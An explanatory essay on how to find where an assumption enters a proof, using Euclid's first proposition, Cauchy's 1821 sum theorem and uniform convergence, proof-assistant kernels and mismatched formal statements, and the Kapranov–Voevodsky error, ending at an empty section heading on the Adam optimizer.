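# How to find where an assumption enters a proof: tracing, counterexamples and machine checking

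## What it means for a proof to need an assumption

A theorem states that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions (also called premises or hypotheses), and its proof is a chain of steps from those assumptions to the conclusion. Someone who reads only the statement cannot tell which step relies on which assumption, whether some step relies on an unstated condition, or whether the theorem would still hold with fewer assumptions. The answers matter to anyone who wants to apply the theorem in a new setting, where one of the assumptions may fail, and to anyone deciding whether to believe the proof.

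Wrong proofs are common, and many have true conclusions. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) recounts a remark by Ralph Boas, a former executive editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, that proofs are wrong "half the time". It therefore helps to ask separately whether the theorem is true and whether this particular proof establishes it.

Authors and reviewers have four ways to find where an assumption enters a proof. They can trace the proof, writing down the assumptions each step uses. They can build a case in which the assumption fails and see whether the conclusion fails too. They can weaken the assumptions one at a time, little by little, until a step or the conclusion fails. They can also write the proof in a language that a computer can check. The first proposition of Euclid's *Elements*, the Greek geometry textbook of about 300 BCE, is short enough to try all four on.

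### Tracing Euclid's first proposition

Euclid claims in Proposition I.1 (Book I, Proposition 1) that one can construct an equilateral triangle on any given segment. He assumes five postulates. The first three let him join two points by a straight line, extend a line, and draw a circle around any centre through any other point. Postulate 4 is that all right angles are equal. Postulate 5, the parallel postulate, is that two straight lines meet if a third line crosses them and the interior angles on one side add up to less than two right angles. He also assumes "common notions", such as the rule that things equal to the same thing equal each other.

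Clark University's *Proposition 1* prints the proof with a justification beside each step. (The justifications are a later tradition; Euclid did not write them.) With the segment called AB, the trace looks like this:

| Step | Justification |
|---|---|
| Draw the circle with centre A through B | Postulate 3 |
| Draw the circle with centre B through A | Postulate 3 |
| Take a point C at which the circles cut one another | none |
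| Join C to A and C to B | Postulate 1 |
| AC = AB, since both are radii of the circle around A | Definition of a circle |
| BC = AB, since both are radii of the circle around B | Definition of a circle |
| AC = BC | Common Notion 1 |
| The triangle ABC is equilateral | Definition of an equilateral triangle |

Nothing on Euclid's list of assumptions guarantees that two circles meet. Postulate 5 is the only postulate about lines meeting, and it concerns straight lines. Heath (1925), in *The Thirteen Books of Euclid's Elements*, calls it a commonplace that Euclid has no right to assume that the circles meet. The trace also shows that the proof does not use Postulates 2, 4 or 5.

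A weakness of tracing by hand is that the result depends on how much the reader takes a postulate to contain. Zeno of Sidon, an Epicurean philosopher of the first century BCE, objected to Euclid's Proposition I.1 on the grounds that the lines AC and BC might meet before C and share the last stretch. The triangle they enclose with AB would then have two sides shorter than AB. Heath answers that Postulate 2 already forbids two straight lines from sharing a segment, but according to Clark University, Zeno's criticism is sound and none of Euclid's postulates covers it.

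### A plane in which the circles miss

The postulates do not imply that the circles cross, because there is a plane in which the postulates hold and the circles do not cross. The proof is supposed to follow from the postulates, so it cannot rely on the drawing to show that they cross.

Consider a plane containing only the points whose coordinates are both rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers), with lengths and angles measured as before. According to lecture notes from Ohio State University, one line still joins any two points, and two lines that are not parallel still intersect. Finding the intersection means solving two linear equations, which takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and these operations on rational numbers give rational results. One can still draw a circle, meaning the set of rational points at a given distance from the centre. All five of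 Euclid's postulates hold as he worded them.

Now put A at (0, 0) and B at (1, 0). A point (x, y) on both circles has to satisfy

x² + y² = 1 and (x − 1)² + y² = 1.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2x − 1 = 0, so x = 1/2. Then y² = 3/4, and y is √3/2 or −√3/2. Since √3 is irrational, neither point is in the rational plane. The circles therefore don't meet there, even though each has rational points as close as one likes to both missing intersections.

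Euclid's theorem itself fails in this plane, along with his proof. The third corner of any equilateral triangle on AB would have to lie on both circles, so no such triangle exists here, and no proof from the same postulates could produce one. The step "take a point C" therefore relies on an unstated assumption that does not follow from the postulates. The plane is a *counterexample*, a case that satisfies every assumption the theorem states but violates its conclusion. Once the missing assumption is added to the list, the same plane becomes a *counter-model*, which satisfies every assumption except the one under test and in which the conclusion fails.

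### How little the repair needs

According to *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine*, an intermediate value theorem closes the gap. Under such a theorem, a quantity that changes continuously from one value to another takes every value in between. As a point moves along the circle around B from A to the far side, its distance from A changes continuously from 0 to 2. Somewhere on the way that distance must equal 1, and there the circles meet. This works, but it relies on the *completeness* of the real numbers, roughly the property that the number line has no gaps, which is a much stronger assumption than the triangle needs.

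Beeson, Narboux and Wiedijk (2017), in *Proof-checking Euclid*, fill the gap with a "circle–circle" axiom that concerns only circles: if one circle has a point inside a second circle and also a point outside it, some point lies on both. For this axiom to hold in a plane with coordinates, completeness is unnecessary. Place the centres at (0, 0) and (d, 0) and let the radii be r and s. Subtracting the equations of the circles gives

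x = (d² + r² − s²) / 2d and y² = r² − x².

Every step here is ordinary arithmetic except the last, which takes one square root of a nonnegative number. So the coordinates need only come from a *Euclidean field*, which is an *ordered field* (a number system with the four arithmetical operations and an order) in which every positive number has a square root. The numbers obtained from the whole numbers by arithmetic and square roots form such a field. Euclid's triangle exists in this field even though the field has many gaps, including π and the cube root of 2.

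A weaker assumption is enough. In a *Pythagorean* field, only sums of squares need to have square roots. Geometrically, this means any segment can be copied onto any line. The rational plane does not allow this, because the point (1, 1) is at distance √2 from the origin and no rational point on the horizontal axis is. Since 3 = 1 + 1 + 1, every Pythagorean field contains √3. Euclid's triangle therefore exists whenever lengths can be copied freely, with no axiom about circles.

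The end of the descent is a field that merely contains √3. On the segment from (p, q) to (p + a, q + b), one possible third corner is

(p + a/2 − b√3/2, q + b/2 + a√3/2),

and if √3 is available then so is this point, whatever the segment. Conversely, suppose that every segment has an equilateral triangle. The one from (0, 0) to (1, 0) does, its third corner has height √3/2 or −√3/2, and doubling the height gives √3 up to sign. So for planes over an ordered field, "I.1 holds" and "√3 exists" are the same condition.

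The condition that every segment is a side of an equilateral triangle is strictly weaker than the circle–circle axiom. The plane whose coordinates have the form a + b√3, with a and b rational, satisfies the condition but not the axiom. In that plane, the circles of radius 1 around (0, 0) and (1/2, 0) would have to cross at height √15/4, which is not a number of this form.

The equivalence is also limited to the plane. In four dimensions the rational numbers are enough, because the point (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) is at distance 1 from both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0). Beeson and colleagues point out that no axiom in Book I of Euclid fixes the dimension.

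### All of Book I, by computer

Beeson and colleagues did for all of Book I what the table above does for one proposition. They wrote each proof as a list of lines, justified every non-trivial line with an axiom, a definition or an earlier theorem, and checked the result with two proof assistants, HOL Light and Coq, rather than by eye. They needed 235 theorems to cover Book I's 48 propositions. About seventy of these belong to what they call "Book Zero", elementary facts about the order of points on a line and about equal lengths, which Euclid uses without stating them. The rest of the extra theorems fill later gaps or restate Euclid's propositions in variant forms. HOL Light has 3 axioms of its own, and they added 36 for the geometry.

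Their proof of I.1 cites the circle–circle axiom where Euclid cites nothing. It first shows that the axiom applies, because the circle around A passes through one point inside the circle around B and one point outside it. The inside point is B itself, and the outside point is D, which lies on the opposite side of A from B. After obtaining C from the axiom, the proof reaches "ABC is equilateral" about halfway through. The second half fills another gap in Euclid's argument by showing that A, B and C do not lie on one straight line, as a triangle requires. If one of the points lay between the other two, a part would equal the whole.

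Many of the other gaps are of the same sort. Euclid reads off the diagram that a point exists, that two points differ, or that a point lies between two others. Most of these gaps, but not all, can be fixed on the spot. In I.9 he bisects an angle by building an equilateral triangle across it and joining the triangle's tip to the angle's vertex, without noticing that these two points may coincide. The paper calls that proof fatally flawed and replaces it. To avoid circular reasoning, it has to prove the early propositions in the order 1, 3, 15, 5, 4, 10, 12, 7, 6, 8, 9, 11.

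They found problems with stated assumptions as well. Postulate 4, on right angles, is superfluous because it follows from the others by a difficult argument about reflections. Proposition I.7 concerns two triangles ABC and ABD with AC = AD and BC = BD. Euclid claims that if C and D lie on the same side of AB, they are the same point, but he never uses the "same side" condition in his proof.

### Used, necessary, hidden, vacuous

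An assumption is *used by the proof* if some step of that proof fails without it. It is *necessary for the theorem* if the statement is false without it, so that no proof can avoid it. Engineers informally call such an assumption *load-bearing*. A *hidden assumption* is a condition that a step needs but the theorem does not state, such as the meeting of the circles in I.1. It can also concern the order of the words "for every" and "there is", as in Cauchy's theorem on sums of continuous functions.

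A proof can use an assumption that its theorem does not need, because whether an assumption is necessary depends on the others on the list. The axiom list of Beeson and colleagues contains both circle–circle and a "line–circle" axiom, under which a line through a point inside a circle meets the circle. Given the rest of the list, each of the two implies the other. Their proof of I.1 uses circle–circle, but I.1 can be proved without that axiom, by a longer route that first derives circle–circle from line–circle. If both circle axioms are deleted, I.1 can no longer be proved, because the rational plane satisfies all the remaining axioms and I.1 is false in it.

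I.7 is the opposite case. If D is the reflection of C in the line AB, then AC = AD and BC = BD, but C and D are different points. Only the assumption that C and D lie on the same side of AB fails, so that assumption is necessary. Euclid's proof does not use it, so the same steps would also prove the false statement that results from dropping the assumption. This shows that the proof is wrong even before we find the bad step, which is a claim Euclid takes from the figure that one angle is smaller than another. Looking for the step that uses a plainly necessary assumption is probably the easiest check a reviewer can make.

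Adding assumptions can introduce a contradiction. A *vacuous theorem* is one whose assumptions contradict each other, so it applies to nothing, even though its proof may be flawless. Clark University suggests, as one possible repair of I.1, a postulate that two circles intersect if their radii add up to more than the distance between their centres. Circles of radius 1 and 10 with centres 1 apart meet that condition but don't intersect, because the small one lies entirely inside the large one. Adding this postulate to the usual facts about distance would therefore make the geometry inconsistent, and every statement in it would be provable, including I.1.

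Beeson and colleagues ran into the same problem in their own first set of axioms. Euclid treats areas by cutting and pasting figures, and two of their axioms covered these moves. The pasting axiom let them join two triangles along a common side into a quadrilateral with a dent in it. The cutting axiom then let them "cut off" a triangle that lay outside the dented figure, so the remainder could have more area than the original. They discovered the contradiction when they tried to prove that all their axioms hold in the ordinary plane of real coordinates. Such a proof rules out contradictions, because a list of assumptions that is true of even one actual thing cannot contradict itself. They fixed the pasting axiom by requiring that the diagonals of the quadrilateral meet. Proving that the sixteen axioms about areas hold in the plane took about six thousand lines.

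### Why failing to do without an assumption proves nothing

Failing to prove a theorem without an assumption doesn't show that the assumption is necessary, because a proof may exist that no one has found. For two thousand years mathematicians tried to derive the parallel postulate from Euclid's other postulates. Proclus tried in the fifth century, and Lagrange had an argument that, according to *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine*, he doubted enough to withhold from publication. As Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reverse Mathematics* (2024) recounts, the question was settled in the nineteenth century by the discovery of geometries in which the other postulates hold and the parallel postulate does not. These counter-models show that the parallel postulate cannot be derived from the others.

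An equally long record of failure can also mean that nobody has found the right idea. Euclid bisects a segment by constructing an equilateral triangle, which requires circles. A simple proof bisects the base of any isosceles triangle without circles, but it seems to have gone unnoticed until H. N. Gupta's 1965 doctoral thesis. Beeson and colleagues, who rely on Gupta's proof, report only that they were unable to prove I.7 without first constructing perpendiculars.

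A counter-model proves that one cannot simply drop the assumption, but not that the assumption is the weakest that will serve. The rational plane shows that Euclid needs something more than his five postulates for I.1, but it doesn't determine whether that is completeness, circle–circle or √3. To settle that, one assumes the theorem and derives the assumption from it, which logicians call a *reversal*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Pythagoras' theorem, which follows from the parallel postulate and, together with the remaining postulates, implies it. The step above from "every segment has an equilateral triangle" to "√3 exists" is also a reversal.

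The strongest evidence that a theorem needs an assumption is a reversal, a proof of the assumption from the theorem. If the theorem implies the assumption, then any set of assumptions that yields the theorem also yields this one, so no other proof can use weaker assumptions. The reversal must not use the assumption itself, which would be circular, and the background postulates, which logicians call the base theory, must not already prove it. If they did, the theorem and the assumption would be equivalent only in the trivial sense that any two provable statements are. A reversal therefore still needs a counter-model to show that the base theory doesn't prove the assumption. Non-Euclidean geometries do this for the parallel postulate, which guarantees that its equivalence with Pythagoras' theorem is not trivial.

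By contrast, a mathematician can keep weakening an assumption for a long time without either kind of proof, and each success is informative by itself because a theorem with a weaker assumption covers more cases. Automatic tools now search large libraries of formal proofs for assumptions stronger than the proofs require.

### What a proof assistant checks

A *proof assistant* is a program, such as Lean, Isabelle or HOL Light, that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. A *formalization* is a statement and proof written in the program's language. In Lean and in Coq (now called Rocq), the user mostly writes short commands, called *tactics*, that tell the program how to try to prove the goal. According to the Rocq manual, these commands gradually build a *proof term*, an explicit record of the whole derivation in a small core language, and a component called the *kernel* verifies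 that this term proves the stated theorem. Tactics may have bugs or rely on guesses, but the kernel rejects any bad proof term they produce, so the user has to trust only the kernel, which its designers keep small.

A kernel cannot use a diagram to fill a gap in a proof. If someone typed in Euclid's proof of I.1 as it stands, the kernel would stop at the point C, because the core language has no way to introduce a point without citing something that provides it. Formalization is therefore very good at exposing hidden assumptions. It is much less help in finding superfluous or contradictory ones, because the kernel accepts a valid derivation even if one of its assumptions is unnecessary or they contradict each other.

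How far one can trust the kernel itself has recently come into question. Beeson and colleagues wrote that using two proof assistants had not really been necessary because each was perfectly reliable. But in 2026 AI models became good at finding bugs in such programs, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) reports a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel, in independent checkers for Lean and in other proof assistants. Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit one without being asked to. The remedy is to check the same proof with several separately written kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura 2026) explains that Lean now comes with four kernels besides the official one. One of the four, con-leche, has a proof of its own consistency, which Anthropic's Claude models wrote under Joachim Breitner's supervision. De Moura notes that even this proof assumes the consistency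 of the set theory in which it takes place. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, con-leche was one of the checkers mathematicians used.

Checking a proof with more kernels does not help if the formal statement is the wrong one. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement". A statement's name does not show this either. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write down a complicated formula, call it the Riemann hypothesis and prove it.

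Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives a two-line definition of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean accepts the definition. But in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The definition omits the usually unstated assumption that a, b and c are positive. Here the slip would soon be noticed, because the kernel would accept no proof of the statement. A slip that makes the statement easier to prove than the intended one is worse, because then the proof goes through.

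Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem from the paper's main one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena counts around 38 of those 290 whose code does not state the main theorem. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, proves one of the paper's corollaries instead. OpenAI had not said that the code in these papers stated the main theorem.

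Somebody therefore has to read the statement and every definition it depends on, which can be long. Axiom, an AI company, recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the definitions that its statement relies on run to about 5,600 lines. A separate team had already formalized many of Euclid's statements in Coq, so Beeson and colleagues could compare their own versions with that team's. They found only minor differences.

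## Cauchy's theorem on sums of continuous functions

Euclid left out the statement that the two circles meet. A proof can also fail because its author treats "for every point there is an index that works" as if it meant "there is an index that works for every point". The best-known case is a theorem that the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy published in his 1821 textbook *Cours d'analyse*.

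Cauchy claimed that if all the terms of a series u₀(x) + u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … are continuous near some value of x, and the series converges there, then its sum s(x) is also continuous near that value. Roughly, a function f is *continuous* if its graph has no jumps. Cauchy's own definition, as Hollings gives it in his Oxford lectures, was that an infinitely small increase in x produces an infinitely small increase in f(x). The series *converges* at x if the sum of its first n terms approaches some number s(x) as n grows.

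Abel, in *Untersuchungen über die Reihe* (1826), recommended Cauchy's book to "any analyst who loves rigour in mathematical demonstrations". In a footnote to the same paper he remarked that this theorem seemed to suffer exceptions, and gave one:

sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …

Every term is continuous, and the series converges for every x. Its sum is x/2 for −π < x < π. At x = π every term is zero, so the sum is 0. The sum is discontinuous there, because it is close to π/2 just below π and close to −π/2 just above it.

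### The proof, line by line

Write sₙ(x) for the sum of the first n terms and rₙ(x) for the remainder s(x) − sₙ(x). If x changes by a small amount α, the change in the sum splits into three parts:

s(x + α) − s(x) = [sₙ(x + α) − sₙ(x)] + rₙ(x + α) − rₙ(x).

Cauchy argued that each part becomes as small as one likes, so the left side does too. Here is what each part relies on:

| Part | Why it is small | What one has to choose |
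|---|---|---|
| rₙ(x) | The series converges at x | n large enough for x |
| sₙ(x + α) − sₙ(x) | A finite sum of continuous functions is continuous | α small enough for n |
| rₙ(x + α) | The series converges at x + α | n large enough for x + α |

The second row requires an α that depends on n, and the third requires an n that depends on α. Each row is correct by itself, but the theorem's assumptions do not guarantee a pair that satisfies both.

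A simpler example than Abel's shows this with numbers. Take the series x + (x² − x) + (x³ − x²) + … for x from 0 to 1. The first n terms add up to xⁿ, so the sum is 0 for every x below 1 and 1 at x = 1. For x below 1 the remainder has size xⁿ, and these are the smallest n that bring it under 0.1:

| x | n |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 230 |
| 0.999 | 2,302 |

Each additional 9 in the decimal expansion of x multiplies the required n by about ten, so no single n works for all x below 1. At x = 1, the remainder is zero for every n.

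We can test the proof at x = 1 by taking a step of size h to the left. The partial sum changes by 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ, and the remainder at the new point has size (1 − h)ⁿ. These add up to 1 for every n and h, so they can't both be small. With h = 0.001 and n = 22, the partial sum changes by only 0.02, but the remainder is 0.98. With the same h and n = 2,302, the remainder is down to 0.1, but the partial sum changes by 0.9.

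The missing assumption is *uniform convergence*. Ordinary convergence at each point, which mathematicians call *pointwise*, differs from it only in word order:

- Pointwise: for every ε > 0 and every x, there is an N such that |rₙ(x)| < ε for all n ≥ N.
- Uniform: for every ε > 0, there is an N such that, for every x, |rₙ(x)| < ε for all n ≥ N.

The proof works under the uniform condition because n can be chosen from ε alone. This choice makes both remainders small wherever x + α may fall, and α can then be chosen small enough for that n.

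nLab's *Cauchy sum theorem*, an entry in an online mathematics wiki, contains a trick for exposing the slip that works on many other proofs. It goes through the argument again with a new letter for every choice: n, n′ and n″ for the three indices, h and h′ for the steps. The three inequalities are then about different quantities, and the last line, which adds them up as if they were about the same ones, is plainly wrong.

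### How Seidel traced it back

Abel had shown that the theorem was false, but finding the faulty step in its proof took another two decades. Seidel's *Note über eine Eigenschaft der Reihen, welche discontinuirliche Functionen darstellen*, which historians usually date to 1847 and the Bavarian academy printed in 1848, started from Dirichlet's proof that Fourier series (sums of sines and cosines like Abel's) converge even when the function they represent jumps. The theorem therefore could not hold in general, and Seidel concluded that its proof must rest on some hidden assumption. He wrote that once one is sure such an assumption exists, it is not hard to find.

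He split the change in the sum into the three parts above and asked what is needed to make both remainders small at once. For a fixed small bound ρ and each step ε away from x, let ν be the smallest index from which the remainders at x and at x + ε all stay below ρ. Because the series converges, ν is finite for every ε. If ν has a largest value N as ε runs through a short interval starting at 0, one can take n = N and Cauchy's proof works. Otherwise ν grows without limit as ε approaches 0, and the proof fails.

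Seidel also answered the objection that if ν grows without limit as ε shrinks to 0, then ν must be infinite at ε = 0, so the series would diverge there, contrary to the assumption. The objection depends on ν varying continuously with ε, which nobody had shown. The assumptions allow ν to be the whole-number part of 1/ε for every ε other than 0 and some finite number at 0. The series with partial sums xⁿ behaves much like this. At distance h from 1, it takes about 2.3/h terms to bring the remainder below 0.1, while at 1 it takes only one.

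Seidel used this failure to prove that if a convergent series of continuous functions has a sum that jumps, then near the jump there are points where the series converges as slowly as one likes. He reasoned backwards from Cauchy's conclusion, which is false for such a series. The rest of Cauchy's deduction is sound, so the hidden assumption must also be false for that series. Seidel left open whether a series could converge this slowly without a jump, so he did not claim that the assumption he had found was the weakest possible.

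At about the same time, George Stokes in Cambridge independently developed a similar idea, which he called "infinitely slow" convergence. He came to it by studying periodic series, not Cauchy's proof, and he wrongly believed the converse that Seidel had left open. Viertel (2020), in *The development of the concept of uniform convergence*, notes that many nevertheless regard Karl Weierstrass as the real inventor of today's concept, often because of an 1841 article.

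### Lakatos's method, and a gap in Abel's own theorem

The philosopher Imre Lakatos used this episode in *Proofs and Refutations* as a model of how mathematics improves. In his account, a proof breaks a conjecture into smaller claims, or lemmas. A *global* counterexample refutes the conjecture, and a *local* one refutes a lemma. Given a global counterexample, one should look for the "guilty lemma" that it also refutes and add that lemma to the theorem as a condition. If the counterexample refutes none of the stated lemmas, then, as the philosopher Gregory Currie explains the rule, the proof must contain a hidden lemma, which one has to find, state and add to the theorem's conditions. Abel's series is such a counterexample. For Lakatos, uniform convergence is a "proof-generated" concept, one that people had little reason to define until they saw a proof that needed it.

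Lakatos contrasted this with what he called exception-barring, in which one retreats to a class of cases that seems safe without asking which step failed. His example was Abel, who gave up the general theorem and proved continuity for power series, that is, series of the form a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …

In 1897 Pringsheim, in *Ueber zwei Abel'sche Sätze, die Stetigkeit von Reihensummen betreffend*, went through Abel's theorems again, and his findings support Lakatos only in part. Abel's Theorem IV, on ordinary power series, is correct, and its proof in effect establishes uniform convergence. That is a good deal more than a retreat to safe ground. Theorem V is another matter. In it the coefficients are continuous functions of a second variable y, and Abel claimed that if the series

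f₀(y) + f₁(y)X + f₂(y)X² + …

converges for some positive X and every y in an interval, then for any positive x below X the sum is continuous in y. His proof uses an upper bound on certain partial sums. Such a bound exists for each y, but there may be no bound that holds for all y together. This is the same mistake as Cauchy's, in the very theorem to which Abel attached his footnote about Cauchy.

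Earlier critics had objected only to the proof. Pringsheim pointed out that the theorem might still be true, since going from X down to a smaller x makes the terms shrink quickly and could have cancelled any unevenness in the convergence. To settle this he constructed a counterexample. Take numbers m₀ = 0 and m₁, m₂, … that grow faster than any geometric progression (k! will do) and set

fₖ(y) = mₖ₊₁y²/(1 + mₖ₊₁y²) − mₖy²/(1 + mₖy²).

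The series converges for every x and y. At y = 0 all the coefficients vanish and the sum is 0. For any other y the coefficients are positive and add up to 1, so at x = 2 the sum is greater than 1. The sum jumps at y = 0 even though the series converges at X = 3 for every y, so Theorem V is false as Abel stated it. The Norwegian mathematician Ludvig Sylow had already found a repair that requires less than uniform convergence. It is enough that one fixed number bounds every term fₖ(y)Xᵏ for all y.

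### Whether Cauchy was mistaken

Cauchy revised the theorem in 1853. The new version, which *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021) gives in English, requires that the sum of the terms from uₙ up to any later point "always becomes infinitely small" for infinitely large n. The word "always" (*toujours*) is new, and historians still disagree about its meaning.

Cauchy showed that his 1853 condition excludes the series sin x + ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x + …, which is Abel's series with π − x in place of x and so jumps at 0. He looked at the remainder after n terms at x = 1/n, which is the sum of sin(k/n)/k over all k above n. This remainder is 0.583 for n = 10 and 0.621 for n = 100. For large n it is very nearly the area under the curve (sin t)/t from t = 1 onwards, which is about 0.6247 (Cauchy printed 0.6244). The remainder therefore does not shrink to 0, and the series fails the condition.

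In *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms*, Bascelli, Blaszczyk and colleagues (2017) argue that the text does not fit the natural modern reading that Cauchy had now added uniform convergence. Cauchy never uses the "for every … there is …" pattern that defines uniform convergence. He writes about infinite numbers n and infinitely small quantities. And if the series already had to converge at every real x, the word "always" could not extend the requirement to any more points.

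They prefer a reading that goes back to the logician Abraham Robinson, who in the 1960s built a rigorous number system containing *infinitesimals*, positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number. On this reading, "always" extends the condition from ordinary values of x to values infinitely close to them, such as 1/n for an infinite n. Robinson proved that the extended condition is equivalent to uniform convergence at the ordinary points. The order of the quantifiers ("for every" and "there is") no longer matters, because "for every x" now includes these additional values. For example, the functions xⁿ converge to 0 at every ordinary x below 1, but at x = 1 − 1/n, where n is infinite, their value is infinitely close to 1/e, or about 0.37.

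How far this clears Cauchy depends on which version of the theorem one means. According to *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022), Robinson took the 1821 theorem to require convergence only at ordinary points, which makes it false, and the 1853 theorem to require it at all points, which makes it true. Detlef Laugwitz went further and argued that Cauchy's so-called errors were correct theorems in Cauchy's own terms. Lakatos later came to suspect that Cauchy meant convergence at *variable* points, which may move as n grows. Judith Grabiner held that Cauchy had not distinguished the two kinds of convergence, and Umberto Bottazzini held that infinitesimals kept him from seeing the difference. Enrico Giusti avoids infinitesimals by reading x = 1/n as an ordinary sequence of points. This handles the example well, but Laugwitz replied that Giusti had not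 translated the general proof in the same way.

The 1853 theorem seems defensible to readers in both camps, since each camp's reading makes it true. The 1821 version is harder to defend because it lacks the word "always", and because the historian Ivor Grattan-Guinness reads the 1853 paper as an admission that the exception was real.

Bascelli and colleagues point out that the infinitesimal proof also has a gap. The 1853 condition makes both remainders infinitesimal for every infinite n. But when n is infinite, the partial sum sₙ has infinitely many terms, so the rule that a finite sum of continuous functions is continuous does not apply to it. The proof needs a further principle, that if the change in sₙ is infinitesimal for every finite n, it is also infinitesimal for at least some infinite n. This is a theorem in Robinson's system, and Robinson found a related principle in an 1829 work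 by Cauchy. Changing the number system therefore moves the difficult step from the remainder to the partial sum.

### How little the repair needs

Uniform convergence is enough to make the sum of a series of continuous functions continuous, but not necessary. Suppose the remainder after n terms is nx/(1 + n²x²) on the interval from 0 to 1. At each fixed x it tends to 0, and we can choose the terms so that the sum is 0 everywhere, which is continuous. But the remainder at x = 1/n is ½ for every n, so the convergence is not uniform. This answers the question that Seidel left open.

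The repaired proof points to a first way of weakening the assumption, since it uses only a single n, whereas uniform convergence also covers every later n. The Italian mathematician Ulisse Dini accordingly required only that for every ε some n makes the remainder smaller than ε at all x. But Hobson showed in *On Modes of Convergence of an Infinite Series of Functions* (1903) that this gains little, because bracketing the terms of any such series in suitable groups makes it uniformly convergent.

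Another way to remove the circularity is to make the step independent of n. This is possible if the partial sums are *equicontinuous*, meaning that at each x the same small step keeps the change in every sₙ below ε. Pointwise convergence is then enough to make the limit continuous. The functions x/n on the real line are equicontinuous and converge to 0, but not uniformly, since x can always be larger than n.

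Cesare Arzelà found the exact condition, now called *quasi-uniform convergence*. In place of one index that works for every x, he allowed a finite list:

For every ε > 0 and every N, there are finitely many indices n₁, …, nₚ, all at least N, such that at every x at least one of them makes the remainder smaller than ε.

The example above satisfies this condition. With ε = 0.1 and N = 10, the indices 10 and 1,000 are enough. The remainder is below 0.1 at index 10 for x up to 0.01, and at index 1,000 for x from 0.01 onwards. The powers xⁿ on the interval from 0 to 1 fail the condition, because for any finite list of indices, all the powers are near 1 when x is close enough to 1.

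A finite list is enough for the step in the second row of the table. Each of the p partial sums allows some positive step size, and the smallest of these is still positive because there are finitely many. With infinitely many indices, there might be no smallest one. To prove continuity at x, we choose N so large that all remainders at x beyond N are below ε, take Arzelà's list for that N, and make α smaller than all p step sizes. Whichever index works at x + α, all three parts of the change are then below ε.

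The converse, a reversal, derives Arzelà's condition from the continuity of the sum. At each point t some index n ≥ N makes the remainder smaller than ε, and since s and sₙ are both continuous, the same n works on a small interval around t. These intervals cover the domain. Hobson applied the Heine–Borel theorem to show that finitely many of them cover a closed, bounded interval, and their indices form the list that Arzelà's condition requires. So on such an interval no condition weaker than Arzelà's guarantees a continuous sum.

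The reversal adds the assumption that the interval is closed. If the point 1 is removed, the powers xⁿ converge to the continuous function 0 on the rest of the interval, but still no finite list of indices works near 1. Maurice Fréchet's general version of the theorem, as translated in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026), deals with this by requiring quasi-uniform convergence only on each subset of the domain that he called "extremal". For an interval, these subsets are its closed, bounded parts.

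### The theorem in mathlib

Mathlib, the community library of mathematics written in Lean, contains the repaired theorem under the name `TendstoUniformly.continuous`. Its two main hypotheses are that the functions converge uniformly to the limit and that enough of them are continuous. Any finite number of functions at the start of a sequence may be discontinuous, since the limit does not depend on them. The domain need not be an interval and the values need not be real numbers. The domain can be any topological space (a set with a notion of nearness), and the values can lie in any space where it makes sense to call two points uniformly close. A companion theorem requires uniform convergence only near each point, so it covers x/n on the whole line. Another, `continuous_of_uniform_approx_of_continuous`, replaces the sequence with a condition much like Dini's: for each degree of closeness, some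 continuous function must approximate the limit that closely everywhere.

In Lean the order of the quantifiers is part of the definition, so a user can't use the pointwise condition as if it were the uniform one. Someone who typed in the 1821 proof would have to supply α before obtaining an index for the point x + α. The continuity of the partial sum at that index would then give a permitted step size, and Lean would require a proof that α, already fixed, is smaller than that step size. There is no such proof, and this is the circular step in the table above.

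### A counterexample that did not lead to the error

Cauchy's proof has only three parts, which made Seidel's task easier. In 1991 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a much longer proof about describing spaces by algebra. One can describe a space, up to continuous deformation, with an *∞-groupoid*, which lists the space's points, the paths between them, the deformations of one path into another, the deformations of those deformations, and so on. An ∞-groupoid is *strict* if the rules for composing these hold exactly, not just up to a further deformation. Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed that a form of strict ∞-groupoid, in which only the inverses are inexact, can describe every space. According to *Semi-strictification of (∞, n)-categories* (2025), this would have cast doubt on the need for the more complicated non-strict versions.

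In 1998 Carlos Simpson gave a counterexample in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*. A strict 3-groupoid stops at the third level of this list, and he proved that none captures the ordinary sphere up to that level. He could not say which step of the earlier proof was wrong, but he suspected the treatment of units, the paths that stay where they are.

The two published proofs contradicted each other, so one had to contain a mistake, but it was not clear which. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used To Be* reports that Voevodsky went through the details for years and remained convinced that the result was right. He did not accept that it was wrong until the autumn of 2013.

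Even then nobody had located the error. In *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017), Simon Henry wrote that most people by then believed Simpson, but that it was still unclear where Kapranov and Voevodsky's paper went wrong. In *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture* (2018), he attributed the main problem to their treating pasting diagrams, which show how the pieces of such a structure fit together, as simpler than they are. In *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories* (2020), Amar Hadzihasanovic traced the error to one sentence in Kapranov and Voevodsky's proof of Lemma 3.4, where they write that "therefore" a sequence of elementary transformations leads from one diagram to another. Hadzihasanovic constructed a counterexample to that sentence, twenty-two years after Simpson's counterexample to the theorem.

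## The convergence proof of the Adam optimizer

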